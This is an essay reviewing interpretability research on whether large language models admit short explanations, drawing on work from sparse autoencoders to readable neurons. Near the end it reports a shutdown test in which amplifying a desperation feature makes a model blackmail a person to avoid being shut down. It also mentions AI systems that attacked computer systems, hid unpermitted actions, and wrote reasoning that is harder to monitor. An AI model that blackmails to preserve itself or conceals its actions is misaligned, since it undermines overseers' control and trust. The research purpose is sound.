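The AI Frontiers essay argues that a paragraph is too short to capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the paragraph is at least a billion times smaller. If it could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. The essay also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem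 long ago.

An explanation of a model does not have to include every fact the model uses, because it does not have to produce the model's answers. A paragraph can explain how a library's catalogue leads readers to a book without containing any of the books. The argument does hold for a description that could replace the model, since anyone working out all the model's answers from that description alone would need every one of those facts.

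Trained networks also use their weights less efficiently than the argument assumes. The 512 neurons in the modular addition network approximate an integral that a programmer could have written in one line. The essay itself mentions that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. Training may need far more weights than the finished computation does, so a large network could still have a short description.

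The essay also compares models with people, who often can't explain their own choices. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may be responding to many small influences, none of them decisive. If a model's outputs arise this way, any short explanation will be wrong, because the accurate one is a long list of weak influences.

The essay's list of past failures is weaker evidence for this. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same picture after researchers randomised layers of the network. A months-long Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, found components involved in one task, but these components explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. The first failure shows only that the methods were bad, and would have happened even if the network had a short description. The second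 fits better with the idea that the model's workings are a long list of special cases, though an incomplete search could also have caused it.

### Facts and the machinery that uses them

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest for stored facts. The machinery that retrieves and combines those facts could have a short description even if the facts do not. Suppose a model stores the birthplaces of 100,000 people, each born in one of 1,000 towns. If the birthplaces follow no pattern, listing them takes about 10 bits per person, or a million bits in total. If explaining how the model retrieves the right town takes 500 bits, that explanation is 2,000 times shorter than the list.

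Claude's feature for familiar names can be described briefly. It helps determine whether the model answers questions about a great many people, and the description doesn't need to list them. The machinery for grammar may also be easy to summarise, since one rule covers countless sentences. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. In their test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice.

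Facts and machinery are hard to separate in practice because they share the same weights. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to see how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

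A reader could follow the recall of either fact through this neuron. But a full account of the neuron would have to list every fact whose recall uses it, and that list can be long even when the function is as simple as "adds John". They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which shortens the account because a reader would not need a new vocabulary for each layer.

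### Arithmetic without an algorithm

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic with a sparse set of important neurons rather than with the few rules that cover every sum. Such rules ought to have made arithmetic easier to summarise than facts. Each of the neurons detects a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond to sums between 90 and 100, and another to sums ending in 5. Neither is enough to determine the answer, but together they favour 95 because it is the only number that fits both patterns.

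The researchers sorted these neurons by the type of pattern they detect, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. The combination of types explained most of the models' accuracy at arithmetic. The same mechanism was already the main source of accuracy early in training.

A behaviour can be hard to compress because of how the network learned it, even when the task has a very short description. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks to be hard to describe where the world is complicated, but these models learned addition, which is simple, in a complicated way.

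How hard a model's workings are to summarise depends on what the summary is for. "Many neurons each support the answers that fit one pattern" is a short and apparently accurate summary of how the models studied do addition. To predict which sums a model will get wrong, a reader would also need to know which patterns the neurons detect and how strongly each one counts. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently, though Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

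### What sparse features leave out

The substitutes that researchers build with sparse autoencoders and transcoders lose a good deal of accuracy. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from 16 million features, which raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

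Attribution graphs start from substitutes like these. Researchers can add the substitute's errors back in for a given prompt so that its output exactly matches the original model's, but the errors then appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. Pruning the graph removes still more of the behaviour. This helps explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

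A feature-level account isn't short either. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, report that even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording. If 100 features are active at each token, a 500-token reply has 50,000 activations to interpret. They tried averaging the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages, which in this example would leave 100 feature activations for the whole reply.

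In one conversation, the answer to "What is the highest number below 100 which does not contain 9?" was 95, which is wrong. The strongest features for single tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature identified incorrect answers to number puzzles. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of description across many turns:

| Test | Features for each token | Features averaged over a turn |
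|---|---|---|
| Identifying the right turn among ten | 95% | 74% |
| Preferred as a complete description of the turn | 23% | 77% |

The averaged features leave out the specific words that make a turn easy to identify, but they keep more of what a reader would want in a summary. Neither test checks whether the features caused the model's reply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural-language autoencoder that compresses activations into ordinary sentences. The descriptions grew more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested. However, each description covers an activation at one point in the computation, not the weights that produced it.

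### Building networks with shorter descriptions

Developers might be able to make networks easier to describe by training them differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do the task.

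One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

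Another circuit determines how many square brackets to close at the end of a nested list. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and used this to make the model close too few brackets. This short explanation predicted an error, which most accounts of circuits in ordinary models have not done.

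On average, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. However, weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, but larger models could be both more capable and easier to interpret. The researchers struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

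These results concern circuits for chosen tasks. The 12 nodes for quotation marks are a tiny part of a model with ten million connections (non-zero weights). The researchers also reported early attempts to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that the sparse model's circuits would explain the ordinary one's behaviour. This would avoid retraining large models, but it would again be unclear whether the substitute uses the same mechanism as the original.

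Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and looks for a shorter description of its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the full set of weights *W* as a sum of components,

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ,

and train the components to meet two further conditions. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Because the components have to add up to the original weights, the method can't invent a mechanism and leave the difference unaccounted for, as a transcoder can.

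This means that training can minimise the length of an explanation. If a network has a million components and uses 100 of them on a given input, naming those 100 takes about 2,000 bits, at roughly 20 bits each. Describing what they do takes more. The explanation for one input could therefore be short even though the explanation of all million components is long.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. It recovered those mechanisms, but it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more robust in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their version learns how much each component matters on each input, then shrinks the unimportant ones by random amounts and checks that the output hardly changes. It worked on somewhat larger toy networks. Neither paper shows how many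 components a large language model would need, or how many of them a person could understand.

### Are the neurons readable already?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that networks had never been as tangled as researchers thought. Much of the case rests on InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the retrained network the first non-trivial one that feels mostly understood, which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording thought might one day be possible.

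InceptionV1 also had the best-known example of a neuron with unrelated functions, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both share. Cammarata finds that when a network has less capacity, its neurons cover broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds, and do not combine unrelated ones.

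The language-model figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Besides the 90% of neurons with one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2–4%. Many apparent exceptions are offshoots of an earlier function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

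*Media Monitor* reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The gap between 0.01% and 90% is probably mostly because the two figures measure different things. Hilton's organisation uses "understanding" to mean being able to deduce how the model will behave, and a good label for a neuron may not make that possible.

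Readable labels may also reflect the reader's interpretation rather than the model's workings. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis ran so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance, so regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

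Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions by using them to make predictions. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to any particular neuron. In a harder test, they used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. They also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions merely sounded plausible.

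Neurons in this model have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values. The stronger the activation, the more the model depends on it and the more accurately the researchers can describe it. However, the 73% figure means that even a single neuron is not fully described.

Interpretable neurons are already useful without a complete account of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped show that most of the tested techniques for making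 a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

### Why readable parts do not give a short account

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a large model would have a great many labels. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total:

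| Family | Sizes compared, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Explaining a single token in the largest model takes 286,000 neurons. A ten-word label for each would come to nearly 2.9 million words, about five times the length of *War and Peace*. The model has about 1.3 million neurons in total, and labelling the positive and negative activations of each would take some 27 million words, or around 160 megabytes. The weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the labels would be more than 300 times shorter but still far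 too long to read.

Some of these neurons may matter so little that a reader could skip them. But skipping them would raise the loss further, and even a small rise can erase a strong model's advantage over a weaker one. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% excludes one block of neurons that was left untouched and is active on every token. Counting that block, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

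The labels would also leave out the connections. 1.3 million neurons form more than 800 billion pairs in different layers, and any pair could interact. Most interactions are presumably negligible, but someone has to find out which ones matter. This can be hard even in a tiny network. In the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network, a clear description of five neurons did not show how often the network makes mistakes.

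An accurate label for part of a model can still fail to explain what that part does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and studied two transcoder features that both seemed to represent green. The features were active on the same token and in similar texts, and both directly made words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

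They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change a given answer. Scores run from 0, for always ranking the right feature first, to 1, for always ranking it last, so guessing scores 0.5. With the usual descriptions, Claude scored 0.446. Adding a list of the later features that each feature influences improved this to 0.355. The usual descriptions are therefore only slightly better than guessing for this task, and better ones must also include a feature's connections, which makes them longer.

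The same problem can arise when researchers look for dangerous behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner found several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that seemed to represent desperation. They tested these on a scenario in which the model learns that someone plans to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail that person to prevent this. The model usually recognises the test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it use blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. The feature that caused blackmail led to later features about acting out of desperation, while the others led to features about discussing desperation.

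Labels also depend on the text used to find them. In response to the neuron findings, testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field began because researchers wanted to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations and anticipate problems before anyone saw them. Predicting a neuron's activity on ordinary text does not show that a label can help with this. A full set of labels would achieve it only if each label held on unfamiliar text and somebody could work out what the labelled parts would do together.

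### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Three publications from the autumn of 2026 seem to point in different directions:

| Publication | Main claim | What it says about a short account of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata, October | Most neurons have one main function | Researchers can study networks directly, but no short summary follows |
| Shone and Dunlap, November | Neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, and the recall of facts is readable | Facts remain spread over many neurons |
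| Lindsey, December | Anthropic's team now favours work that can help with safety soon | A complete account has proved difficult |

The three are compatible, because the first two are about the parts of a network and the third is about the whole. Cammarata is also optimistic about method, because if neurons are readable, researchers can run large numbers of experiments on the network itself, many of them carried out by AI agents, without first building a substitute. That could make a complete account much easier to produce without making it any shorter.

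Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" in such cases and which parts of its situation influenced its decision.

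An explanation of one decision may need to include only the few influences that made the difference, even if the model as a whole can't be described briefly. Investigators can test these influences by changing the prompt or the activations. The team still tries to describe models more generally, but now does so at several levels of abstraction instead of relying on a full list of components and their interactions.

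Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining its workings completely. Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for monitoring models in use, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
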